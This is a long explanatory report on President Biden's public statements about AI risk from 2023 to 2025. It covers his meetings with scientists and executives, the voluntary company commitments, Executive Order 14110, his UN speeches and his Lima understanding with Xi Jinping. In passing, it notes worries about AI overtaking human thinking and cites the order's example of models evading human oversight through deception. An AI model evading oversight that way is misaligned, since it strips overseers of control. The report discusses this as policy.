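# President Biden's public statements on artificial intelligence risk, 2023 to 2025

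## How Biden described the danger in his first meetings on AI, April to June 2023

Joe Biden, president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025, spoke publicly about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) from April 2023 until his last week in office. He addressed reporters, scientists, company chiefs, the United Nations and the American people. His first statements, between April and June 2023, were brief, and in two of them he told his listeners that he needed them to teach him.

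ChatGPT made AI an issue that Biden had to address. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and it drew a million users in five days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks*. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and other technology leaders called on laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems. Soon afterwards, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, quit Google to talk more openly about the risks, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise' but comes with risks*. The White House had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, which set out five nonbinding principles for developers.

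### What counts as his own statement

In this report, Biden's statements are his prepared remarks (speeches written in advance, usually with staff), his asides and answers to reporters, and statements he signed. They do not include aides' recollections of what he said or official summaries of closed meetings.

The White House gave its own account of a May 4, 2023, meeting with company chiefs in *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (American Presidency Project, 2023). The readout credits "the President and Vice President" with listing risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. But Biden only dropped by the meeting. News agencies quoted three sentences from a video of his visit, and none of the listed risks appears in them.

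Biden's prepared remarks show what his administration was willing to have him say. His answers to shouted questions are probably closer to what he thought, though he had no time to choose his words.

### From "it could be" to "enormous danger"

On April 4, 2023, Biden met the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. According to the transcript, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology* (2023), he said that AI could help with disease and climate change, but that "we" also had to address its potential risks to society, the economy and national security. He mentioned privacy, bias and disinformation, and said technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

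As the public part ended, a reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be."

That answer was mild, but the coverage made it sound sterner. The headline of an Associated Press report in Fortune, Miller's *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (2023), made executives responsible for addressing those three risks. Biden did say companies had a duty to make sure their products were safe, but the "we" who had to address the risks to society meant his own government, or the country at large. The council then met with him in private (Ambrose, 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*).

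A month later he sounded more alarmed. On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden stopped by and told the four executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger." He said he knew they understood this and hoped they could "educate us" about what protections society most needed. The Manila Bulletin's *W. House says tech giants have moral duty on AI*, a news agency report, has the fullest version of the quotation.

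The change from "could be" to "enormous danger" is weak evidence that Biden's view had changed, because the settings were different. In April he was answering a reporter's yes-or-no question, while in May he was telling the people who built the systems that they had a duty, in a clip the White House then posted. He did not say what the danger was. Something he saw or heard in the four weeks between might have changed his mind, but nothing he said in public shows it.

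### The worried scientists of June 1

On June 1, Biden discussed AI in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023), in a passage on the world the cadets were entering. He said technologies from AI to 3D printing could change the character of conflict itself. He then recalled meeting eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and said, "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning." He called this "a lot to deal with" and an incredible opportunity.

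The worry he was passing on is usually called loss of control, the possibility that AI systems come to outthink people, who can then no longer direct them. Biden mentioned only the outthinking, and this is the only time he relayed the worry in his public statements on AI. He said that some scientists held it, which implies that others in the room did not, and he did not say whether he shared it. The Washington Examiner nevertheless opened its story with Biden himself warning that AI could one day overtake human thinking. Fox News more accurately wrote that he had told the graduates about scientists' warnings.

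Two days earlier, a large group of researchers and executives, including Altman, had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Biden did not mention the statement. In the same speech, he called climate change an "existential threat", a phrase he did not use for AI.

Biden did not name the eight people he met in the Oval Office, and neither did the two news reports. They cannot have been the four company chiefs he met in May, or the science council, which met him in a different room. The eight experts he met in San Francisco were also a different group, despite the matching number, because that meeting came nineteen days after the speech. In the September *Remarks by President Biden Before Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, Biden (2023) said he had met "10, 12" major figures in AI who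 differed vastly over its potential and its dangers. They may or may not include the Oval Office group, but his description fits the "some" of June 1, since both indicate that the people briefing him disagreed. By September he was also using stronger language himself, warning of a "profound risk" if the country did not handle AI well.

### San Francisco, June 20

The San Francisco meeting, at the Fairmont hotel, is the best documented of the four. The White House gave reporters the guest list, which appears in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023* (Gangitano, 2023). There were eight guests besides Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser.

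Three of the guests were known for their AI research. Fei-Fei Li co-directed Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and had earlier led AI work at Google Cloud. Oren Etzioni had run the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory. Joy Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, after researching errors in facial analysis software. Two other guests were prominent critics of the technology industry. Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, and Jim Steyer, a children's advocate, had founded Common Sense Media. Rob Reich taught political science at Stanford and worked on the ethics of technology. Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley chemist, had shared a Nobel Prize for gene editing. Sal Khan's online school, Khan Academy, was using AI in a tutoring program.

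None of the guests came as the head of a large AI company, as the White House intended. MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI* quotes its description of them as people outspoken on jobs, children, bias and prejudice. But Biden was also in the area to raise money for his re-election, and Boak (2023) reported in *Biden discusses risks, promises of artificial intelligence with tech leaders* that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had hosted one of the fundraisers the day before.

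Reporters were in the room for four minutes. In his *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden began with benefits, saying that AI already made it easier to search the internet and avoid traffic, and that it would change teaching and help with disease and climate change. He then named the same three risks as in April, to society, the economy and national security, and the same particular harms of lost privacy, bias and disinformation. He listed what his administration had done so far, said "I have a lot to learn", and asked the reporters to leave. They shouted questions about his son Hunter's guilty plea, but none about AI.

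His prepared remarks kept to harms that people could already see, or nearly see. They did not mention the worry he had passed on to the cadets, though this would have been a natural place to repeat it if he had adopted it as his own.

The only accounts of what happened after 1:17 come from the guests. The talk cannot have lasted much more than an hour and a half, because the president's motorcade left the hotel at 2:50. Steyer told the Los Angeles Times that Biden was really engaged and spoke about what AI might do to democracy. Steyer had told the president that young people stood to win or lose the most. Reich and others called Biden "very engaged" and said he asked good questions, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story. The White House included that story in its own press round-up, the American Presidency Project's *ICYMI* (2023), and round-ups of that kind favor positive coverage.

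Ten days later, Li and Reich published their account in an article for Stanford HAI (2023). They wrote that they had told the president this was America's "moonshot moment" for AI, and that the government should invest in it as it had in NASA. They argued that industry dominated the field while universities lacked the computing power to keep up. They treated deepfakes (fabricated audio, video or images of real people) as a near-term threat, but also warned against stifling innovation. It is unclear how much of the article they said in the meeting. Neither their account nor Steyer's mentions AI escaping human control.

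### Social media as the precedent

Biden argued in almost the same words on April 4, June 20 and July 21 that social media has shown the harm powerful technology can do "without the right safeguards in place". In April he described that harm as damage to mental health and self-image, and feelings of hopelessness, especially among young people.

Biden argued that safeguards for AI should come first because social media had spread quickly while government did little, and the damage became plain only once the products were in wide use. The comparison was useful to a politician because parents already knew the harm he meant, and he did not have to settle any argument among scientists about what AI might one day do.

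The comparison also had limits. Each time he made it, Biden went straight on to ask Congress to pass privacy legislation that would strictly limit data collection, ban advertising targeted at children, and require companies to put health and safety first. Those are mostly remedies for social media, and they would do little about a system that could plan better than its makers, or one that helped someone build a weapon. The comparison also only holds if society has time to notice the damage and repair it, which people who fear loss of control doubt.

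By October 30, 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, Biden had gone from comparing AI with social media to saying that AI itself "makes social media more addictive" (*Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). He explained that companies use teenagers' personal data to work out what will keep them on their devices. This was a stronger point because it described something AI was already doing.

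### "The last 50 years"

Biden also said repeatedly that more technological change lay just ahead than the last 50 years had brought, though the length of time he gave varied. In San Francisco he introduced it with "As I've said before." He had already made the claim, and tied it to artificial intelligence, in *Address to Joint Session of Congress* (Biden, 2021), well before ChatGPT.

| Date | Audience | Period that would bring more change than the last 50 years |
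|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2021 | Congress | 10 years |
| June 20, 2023 | Experts in San Francisco | 10 years |
| July 21, 2023 | Leaders of seven AI companies | 10 years, "or even in the next few years" |
| October 30, 2023 | Guests at the signing of Executive Order 14110 | 10 years, "maybe the next 5" |
| September 24, 2024 | United Nations General Assembly | 2 to 10 years |

Biden always gave ten years as the outer limit. In July 2023 he added a nearer limit of a "few" years, which may well be fewer than the five he gave in October. His confidence also varied. In July, when he announced the companies' voluntary commitments, he called the idea "an astounding revelation to me", although he had put it to Congress more than two years before (Biden 2023, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*). In October he called it "a fact". Later, at the United Nations, he softened this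 to "I argue" (American Presidency Project transcript).

He never said how to measure technological change or where the figure came from, so nobody can score the forecast, even though its two-year version ran out in September 2026. He hardly changed the wording, but he went from using the forecast as a reason to speed up to using it as a reason to be careful. In 2021 he used it to argue for spending, saying that America was falling behind in research and China was closing in. In San Francisco he used it to introduce a list of AI's everyday conveniences. At the United Nations he followed it within a few sentences with warnings about deepfakes and bioweapons.

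### What aides said had shaped his view

Everything in this section is second-hand. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports an interview that Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the Associated Press when Biden signed the order. Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and had seen bad poetry written by AI and fake images of himself and his dog. According to Reed, Biden had also heard voice cloning, which can fabricate a whole conversation from three seconds of a person's speech.

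Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, dates Prabhakar's first AI demonstration for Biden to March 2023, when she brought a laptop into the Oval Office. So Biden had seen these systems at work before he told a reporter that the danger remained to be seen. According to Quartz's retelling of her story, his first prompt to ChatGPT concerned a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware, and they then asked it to explain the case as if to a first grader. She also showed him an AI-generated picture of his dog Commander behind the Oval Office desk.

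When he signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, Biden said he had watched a deepfake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?"

Reed is the only source for the account of Biden watching *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed, who watched it with him during a weekend at Camp David, said that if Biden had not been concerned before, "he saw plenty more to worry about". However, the film opened in American cinemas in July 2023, after all four of the spring statements. When Biden told the cadets about machines overtaking human thinking, he cited the scientists in his office.

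## What Biden said companies and government must do, July 2023 to March 2024

In the summer of 2023, Biden moved from describing the dangers of AI to proposing responses. Companies would first make promises, and the government would then make rules. He announced the companies' promises on July 21 in a six-minute speech in the White House's Roosevelt Room, in front of leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

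### Three duties for companies

Biden called the voluntary commitments "real" and "concrete" and grouped them under safety, security and trust, according to the White House transcript. For safety, companies had to make sure their technology was safe before releasing it, by testing it, assessing the risks and publishing the results. For security, they had to protect their models from cyberattack, manage risks to national security and share good practice. To earn trust, they had to label AI-generated content, root out bias, protect privacy and shield children.

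Biden called the companies' voluntary commitments "a promising step" but said that managing the risk would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight." He promised executive action "in the weeks ahead", and it came fourteen weeks later.

The seven companies agreed to eight commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023). In several places, the companies promised less than Biden suggested in his summary.

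| Biden's summary | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| Test systems and assess their risks before release | Run red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, on major new models. The subjects include weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias. No test result would oblige a company to hold a model back. |
| Make the results public | Publish safety evaluations, but those on dangerous capabilities only as far as is "responsible". |
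| Safeguard models against cyber threats | Limit staff access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine what a model produces) and set up a program to detect insider threats. |
| Label content that AI has made or altered | Develop watermarks or records of origin for realistic audio and visual content. The pledge leaves out text. |

The companies also limited five of the eight commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The frontier then consisted of systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Fist (2023), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that these commitments would not cover a new model only as capable as GPT-4. So on the day Biden spoke of making products safe before release, the five commitments did not cover any product the companies were selling.

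The companies' voluntary commitments also had no deadline, inspector or penalty. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that there was no way to hold companies to their word. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said the group and the administration agreed that voluntary commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech". She was right that the administration agreed, since the White House had described the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

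### Whether the companies kept their word

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories, including eight more companies that had signed in September 2023 and Apple, which had signed in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

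The average score was 53%. The seven companies that had appeared with Biden averaged 69%, with scores ranging from 36.7% for Inflection to 80% for Anthropic and 83.3% for OpenAI. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-team tests had covered every risk on the list, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The eight companies that made audio or visual models did well on labeling, averaging 83.9%.

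The companies did worst on security, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the average cannot be higher than 20.8% if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators.

A low score may only mean that a company did not disclose its work. The companies had promised to publish reports under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their defenses in public. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did, because they may have planned much of this work anyway.

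Even so, the study gives some basis for judging Biden's two adjectives. "Real" was fair, because the companies published evidence of doing much of what they had promised. "Concrete" is harder to defend, because the two scorers disagreed on almost a quarter of their first scores, which Wang and colleagues attributed largely to ambiguous wording. For example, it is impossible to say exactly when a company has kept the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

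### "It must be governed"

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set rules for AI, on October 30, 2023. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said that AI "must be governed" and that there was "no other way around it, in my view". He also called the order the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety.

Biden began by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to demand proof of safety from AI companies. He then said the Energy Department would ensure that AI created no "chemical, biological, or nuclear risks", and that the Defense and Homeland Security departments would develop "game-changing cyber protections". The instructions he signed were more modest. They required the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating whether a model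 could produce such threats, along with guardrails to reduce them. The other two departments each had to run a pilot project on using AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

Biden spoke most vividly about deepfakes, which he said people were already using to smear reputations, spread fake news and commit fraud. After joking about one he had seen of himself, he said that a cloned voice could fool even its owner, and that fraudsters could use it to get money from frightened relatives. In response, he would have the Commerce Department help develop standards for watermarking and labeling AI content, so that when your loved ones heard your voice on the phone, they would "know it's really you".

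Labels cannot deliver that, because a watermark identifies only the output of tools whose makers chose to add one. A fraudster can pick a tool without it, so a call with no watermark could be genuine or fake. The promise makes more sense as a sign of what worried him. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order* that he particularly wanted to stop scammers from phoning older Americans in a loved one's voice.

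Biden offered government help in developing technology to protect personal data. He also promised guidance to keep biased AI tools from deciding who gets housing, benefits or a job, and best practices for the criminal justice system. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former administration official, told Boak and O'Brien that police use of AI was one of the hardest problems for the federal government, because facial recognition works unevenly across racial groups and has contributed to mistaken arrests.

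Biden was vaguer about jobs. In July he had said that AI could "disrupt jobs and industries". Now he asked for a report on AI's likely effect on the labor market and said the government would defend workers' rights to a fair wage and to organize. He did not say in either speech which jobs he had in mind, or how many.

### Did companies have to prove their systems safe?

Biden's largest claim in the speech was that he would use the Defense Production Act to make companies "prove—prove—that their most powerful systems are safe" before anyone could use them. He used the word "prove" three times, so the choice was deliberate. He then explained that companies would have to tell the government about the large systems they were developing and share "rigorous independent test results".

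In section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". He defined these as large, general-purpose models that are, or could easily be modified to be, good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating hacking, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is a form of loss of control, a risk he did not mention in his speech that day.

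Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the reporting requirements depended on computing power. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report it. A cluster of that size, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days.

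Companies above the threshold had to report three things:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it
- who held the model weights, and how they secured them
- how any model they had finished had performed "in relevant AI red-team testing"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. The word "any" left a gap, because a company that had not run such a test had no results to report.

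Biden was right that companies had to tell the government what they were building and share test results. But section 4.2 did not require independent tests, so a company could submit its own. It also set no pass mark, waiting period or approval step, so a company could have reported an alarming result, described what it had done about it, and released the model the same day.

Section 2 of the order, a statement of principles, comes closest to his claim. There he wrote that AI needed mechanisms to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". That statement guided federal agencies but put no duty on companies. Biden described the reporting rule as a duty to satisfy the government, but it only required companies to inform the government. The rule would still have been useful, since officials would often have learned about a powerful model while its maker was still training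 it.

The Commerce Department did not propose turning the duty into a permanent regulation until September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. According to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to report every quarter.

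### Too heavy or too weak

Industry groups objected to the order within hours. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, which represents Amazon, Google and Meta, said it put any AI investment "at risk of being shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats", according to FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order*. The US Chamber of Commerce saw promise in the order but thought its short, overlapping deadlines would lead to badly informed rules.

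Republicans in Congress took up the case against Biden's AI order at a March 2024 hearing, published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the subcommittee that the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute saw a shift toward requiring innovators to get permission.

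These objections apply to the order as Biden described it in his speech, where he overstated the rule and made it easier to attack. Section 4.2 gave no official the power to shut down a model, and no company needed permission to release one.

Another witness, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, had the more specific worry that companies might limit their own growth to stay under the reporting threshold, as quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*. That could happen, but the threshold was so high that it probably applied only to a few of the richest developers, who had strong reasons to keep growing.

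The legal objection was stronger. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, said the Defense Production Act exists to secure critical goods in a war or an emergency, and that an AI emergency would have no natural end. Twenty state attorneys general had made a similar argument to the Commerce Department the month before, saying that the act lets the government encourage production, but the order regulated technology. Senator Mike Rounds told Politico that "There's not a national emergency" on AI (*Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024).

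The administration replied that the threat to national security justified using the act. In the order, Biden tied the reports to supply by saying they would ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That argument is strained, and his comparisons to wartime mobilization and COVID vaccines in the speech did not strengthen it, because in both cases the country needed more of something.

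At the hearing, Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order as a balance between innovation and fairness. He quoted an earlier witness, Rumman Chowdhury, who had said, "Brakes help you drive faster." He also reminded Republicans that their own witnesses at an earlier hearing had praised the order as a first step and said the executive branch could not finish the job without Congress.

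That was also the main criticism from people who wanted more. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, strongly supported the order. But she told FedScoop that it would be hard to carry out, and that the government would have to protect privacy by technical means "while we wait on the Congress to act". Biden agreed with this criticism, so the White House had no reply to it.

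### What he asked Congress to do

At the signing, Biden called the order bold, then said, "We need Congress to act." He thanked Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, for working on AI legislation, and said he would meet Schumer's bipartisan group the next day. He himself described laws with much the same privacy protections, largely for children, that he had been requesting since April.

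His most prominent appeal was a brief passage near the end of the State of the Union address on March 7, 2024. In a list of measures he hoped both parties would support, he asked for a children's privacy law, then urged Congress to "harness the promise of AI to protect us from peril" and to "ban AI voice impersonations", according to the official transcript (White House, 2024). VentureBeat's *Pres. Biden calls upon Congress to ban AI voice impersonation* (2024) instead has "and protect us from its peril". Biden probably misread the line, which changed AI from the source of the danger to a protection against it.

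In October 2023, Biden had said that people had a right to know when a voice was artificial, and had proposed labels. In his March 2024 speech he went further and called for a ban on AI voice impersonation. Two months earlier, somebody had used AI to fake his voice in a robocall scam, according to Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations* (2024). That may explain the change, though he did not mention the calls. He also did not say what would count as impersonation. Taken literally, the ban would have covered an actor who licenses a copy of their voice, or a patient who uses one after losing the ability to speak.

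Biden did not ask Congress in any of these three speeches to make safety tests compulsory or to let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. He spoke generally of new laws and oversight, but the specific laws he named concerned privacy, children or fake voices. His October claim would have been true only if there had been a law on testing and release.

### Revocation

Because the reporting rule rested on an executive order, the next president could cancel it on his own. Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Trump also told two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under those orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. The companies' voluntary commitments stayed in place because they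 did not depend on Biden's order.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (White House, 2026), which invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). Trump ruled out using the order to create mandatory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Biden's order had required companies to share test results, but not the models themselves.

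## How Biden spoke of AI between nations

Biden argued that countries had to govern AI together, making the case most fully at the United Nations General Assembly on September 24, 2024. He also argued that the United States had to stay ahead in building it, and pressed this hardest in his last full week in office, in January 2025.

### Two speeches to the General Assembly

In his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* on September 19, 2023, Biden devoted about 150 words to AI, roughly 4% of the speech. They came between his plans for reforming international institutions and a description of America's regional partnerships. He said AI had "enormous potential and enormous peril", nearly the phrase he had used to four company chiefs in May. He wanted systems to be safe before their release to the public and promised to work on this with other leaders, "including our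 competitors".

He also wanted to "make sure we govern this technology, not the other way around". That may echo the worry about loss of control that he had passed on to Air Force cadets in June, but he did not explain the line, and it could equally express other concerns, such as software deciding who gets a loan.

A year later, in *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2024), his final speech to the Assembly, Biden spent about 330 words, or a tenth of the speech, on AI. It was his last subject before the closing passage on democracy. After his familiar line about the last 50 years, he said AI would change how people live, work and fight wars. He said it could speed up science but also brought "profound risks, from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons".

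Those four items amount to two dangers, disinformation and biological weapons, since deepfakes are a way of spreading disinformation and a new pathogen becomes a bioweapon when used to do harm. Biden had talked about fake content since 2023. In his October 2023 speech he had mentioned biological weapons mainly as something for the Energy Department to guard against, but here they were half the list. He left out privacy and bias, which he had named at home since April 2023.

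He then admitted to the Assembly that nothing was certain about how AI would evolve or how people would use it. "No one knows all the answers," he said, and he offered two questions.

Biden's first question was "How do we as an international community govern AI?" He said that countries and companies were racing toward "uncertain frontiers", and that work on safety had to be equally urgent. He wanted countries to share the benefits fairly and use AI to narrow the gap in access to digital technology. His second question was whether AI would support or undermine the principles that human life has value and that everyone deserves dignity. He warned against giving dictators "more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. He finished by saying that leaders might well face "no greater test" in the years ahead than how they handled AI.

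Biden left his first question mostly unanswered. He described what good governance would achieve, but he did not propose a treaty, an inspectorate or a new institution. He also did not mention the planned international scientific panel on AI or the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN members had just committed to creating both in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that same week, according to the legal and policy site Just Security.

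### What the two agreements asked of states

Biden cited two achievements: the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which he said would "start developing global rules of the road", and a declaration on responsible use that 60 countries had joined. Neither created new legal obligations for any state.

The United States led the work on the resolution, and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on March 21, 2024. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024) mostly "encourages" governments to take steps such as promoting risk tests before systems are used, and labels for AI-generated content where technically feasible. It also calls on them to help developing countries get access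 to the technology. Its firmest request is that states "refrain from or cease" using AI systems they cannot operate in line with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. Much of the rest applies only "where appropriate" and in line with each country's own priorities, so a government could support the resolution and change very little.

The Assembly also limited the resolution to "the non-military domain". The resolution's paragraph on risks covers discrimination, damage to reliable information, accidents and "malicious actors", but does not name biological weapons. Given these limits, it was fair for Biden to use the modest verb "start".

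The declaration Biden described as being on "the Responsible Use of AI" was probably the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, judging by the name and the number of countries he gave. The United States had launched it in The Hague in February 2023. Biden put the number of countries at 60, but Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed the declaration by March 2024, while people from 60 countries attended the first meeting. Either more states joined over the summer or Biden was counting attendance.

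States that endorsed the declaration said they would implement ten measures. These included reviewing whether their uses of military AI were lawful and having senior officials oversee the development of high-consequence systems, including weapons. States were also to train the people who use these systems, test the systems rigorously, and be able to respond when one behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration neither changes nor adds to states' existing legal duties. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the declaration.

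Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* that China was "notably absent" from the 45 countries that had joined the declaration on military AI by mid-November 2023. China did support the resolution, which left out military AI. None of the declaration's ten measures mentions nuclear weapons.

### The understanding with Xi Jinping

Biden met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to ..." and stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the statement about nuclear weapons before (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record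 Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*).

All of that comes from officials. In his public remarks in Lima, published in Biden and Xi's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden spoke only one sentence about AI, saying that the two countries had brought their experts together "to discuss risks and safety". He did not mention nuclear weapons, but he was speaking before the talks began and could hardly have announced their result.

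The understanding was valuable mainly because of who made it. Neither government is likely to have wanted a machine to make this decision, so they gave up little by agreeing. They did not say what counts as human control, or how each side could check on the other. A person could still give the order on the advice of an AI system that had misread a radar signal, and both governments could say that a human had been in control.

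In Lima, Biden and Xi also disagreed about technology. Xi publicly complained of "small yard, high fences", adapting American officials' phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of advanced technologies. According to the readout, Biden told him that the United States would continue to prevent others from using advanced American technology to undermine its security. Biden had told the General Assembly much the same in September, a few minutes before asking how the world should govern AI.

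### "We must stay in the lead"

On January 13, 2025, a week before he left office, Biden gave a speech on his foreign policy at the State Department. He claimed that his administration had strengthened America by "taking the lead on artificial intelligence", and he urged his successor to continue his work on AI and clean energy. On AI, he said, "we are in the lead and we must stay in the lead", according to the White House transcript. He added that the country must not "offshore" AI as it had once offshored computer chips.

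Biden said that AI could reshape economies, governments and societies, and that the United States and its "closest allies" had to lead so that people's rights, safety and data were protected. In September he had asked what "we as an international community" should do, but now he wanted a much smaller group to lead, and he did not mention the United Nations in the passage on AI. Two days later, in his farewell address, he said that China must not lead.

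On January 14, 2025, Biden signed an order meant to keep AI development in the United States. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to private companies for AI data centers. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) wrote that the country could not take its lead for granted and would not let itself be "out-built". He promised that the order would speed up the move to clean energy without imposing new costs on American families. He mentioned AI safety once, in a list of things the order would improve, and named none of the dangers he had described at the UN. According to the order, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Biden Issues Executive Order Governing AI Infrastructure*, competitors "are racing to take the lead".

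Biden used graver language for climate change than for AI. Moments after the AI passage on January 13, 2025, he called climate change "the single greatest existential threat to humanity". At the UN in 2023, he had also said that his administration treated the climate crisis as an existential threat to all of humanity. He did not call AI an existential threat in either UN speech or in January 2025, though others used similar language. His UN ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said when she presented the AI resolution that the technology "poses existential, universal challenges". On the day of Biden's 2024 speech, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named the climate crisis and AI as "two existential threats". Just Security wrote that Biden had echoed Guterres's concerns, but Biden's phrase "profound risks" is weaker and could refer to harms well short of extinction.

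This ranking is consistent with his remark that there may be no greater test of leadership than AI, because a problem can be less deadly than climate change and still be harder for governments to handle. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, pointed out in the same UN debate that AI lacked the yearly conference and international framework that climate change had.

### Can a country race and make rules together with its rivals?

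The case against combining the two claims starts with testing. Suppose the United States and China would both rather test a powerful system for six months before using it. If either expects the other to gain ground during those months, it has a reason to cut its tests short. A shared rule would help only if each country could check that the other was obeying it, which might mean showing its most advanced systems to its rival. Export controls make agreement harder still, because the United States would be asking China to accept limits while denying it technology.

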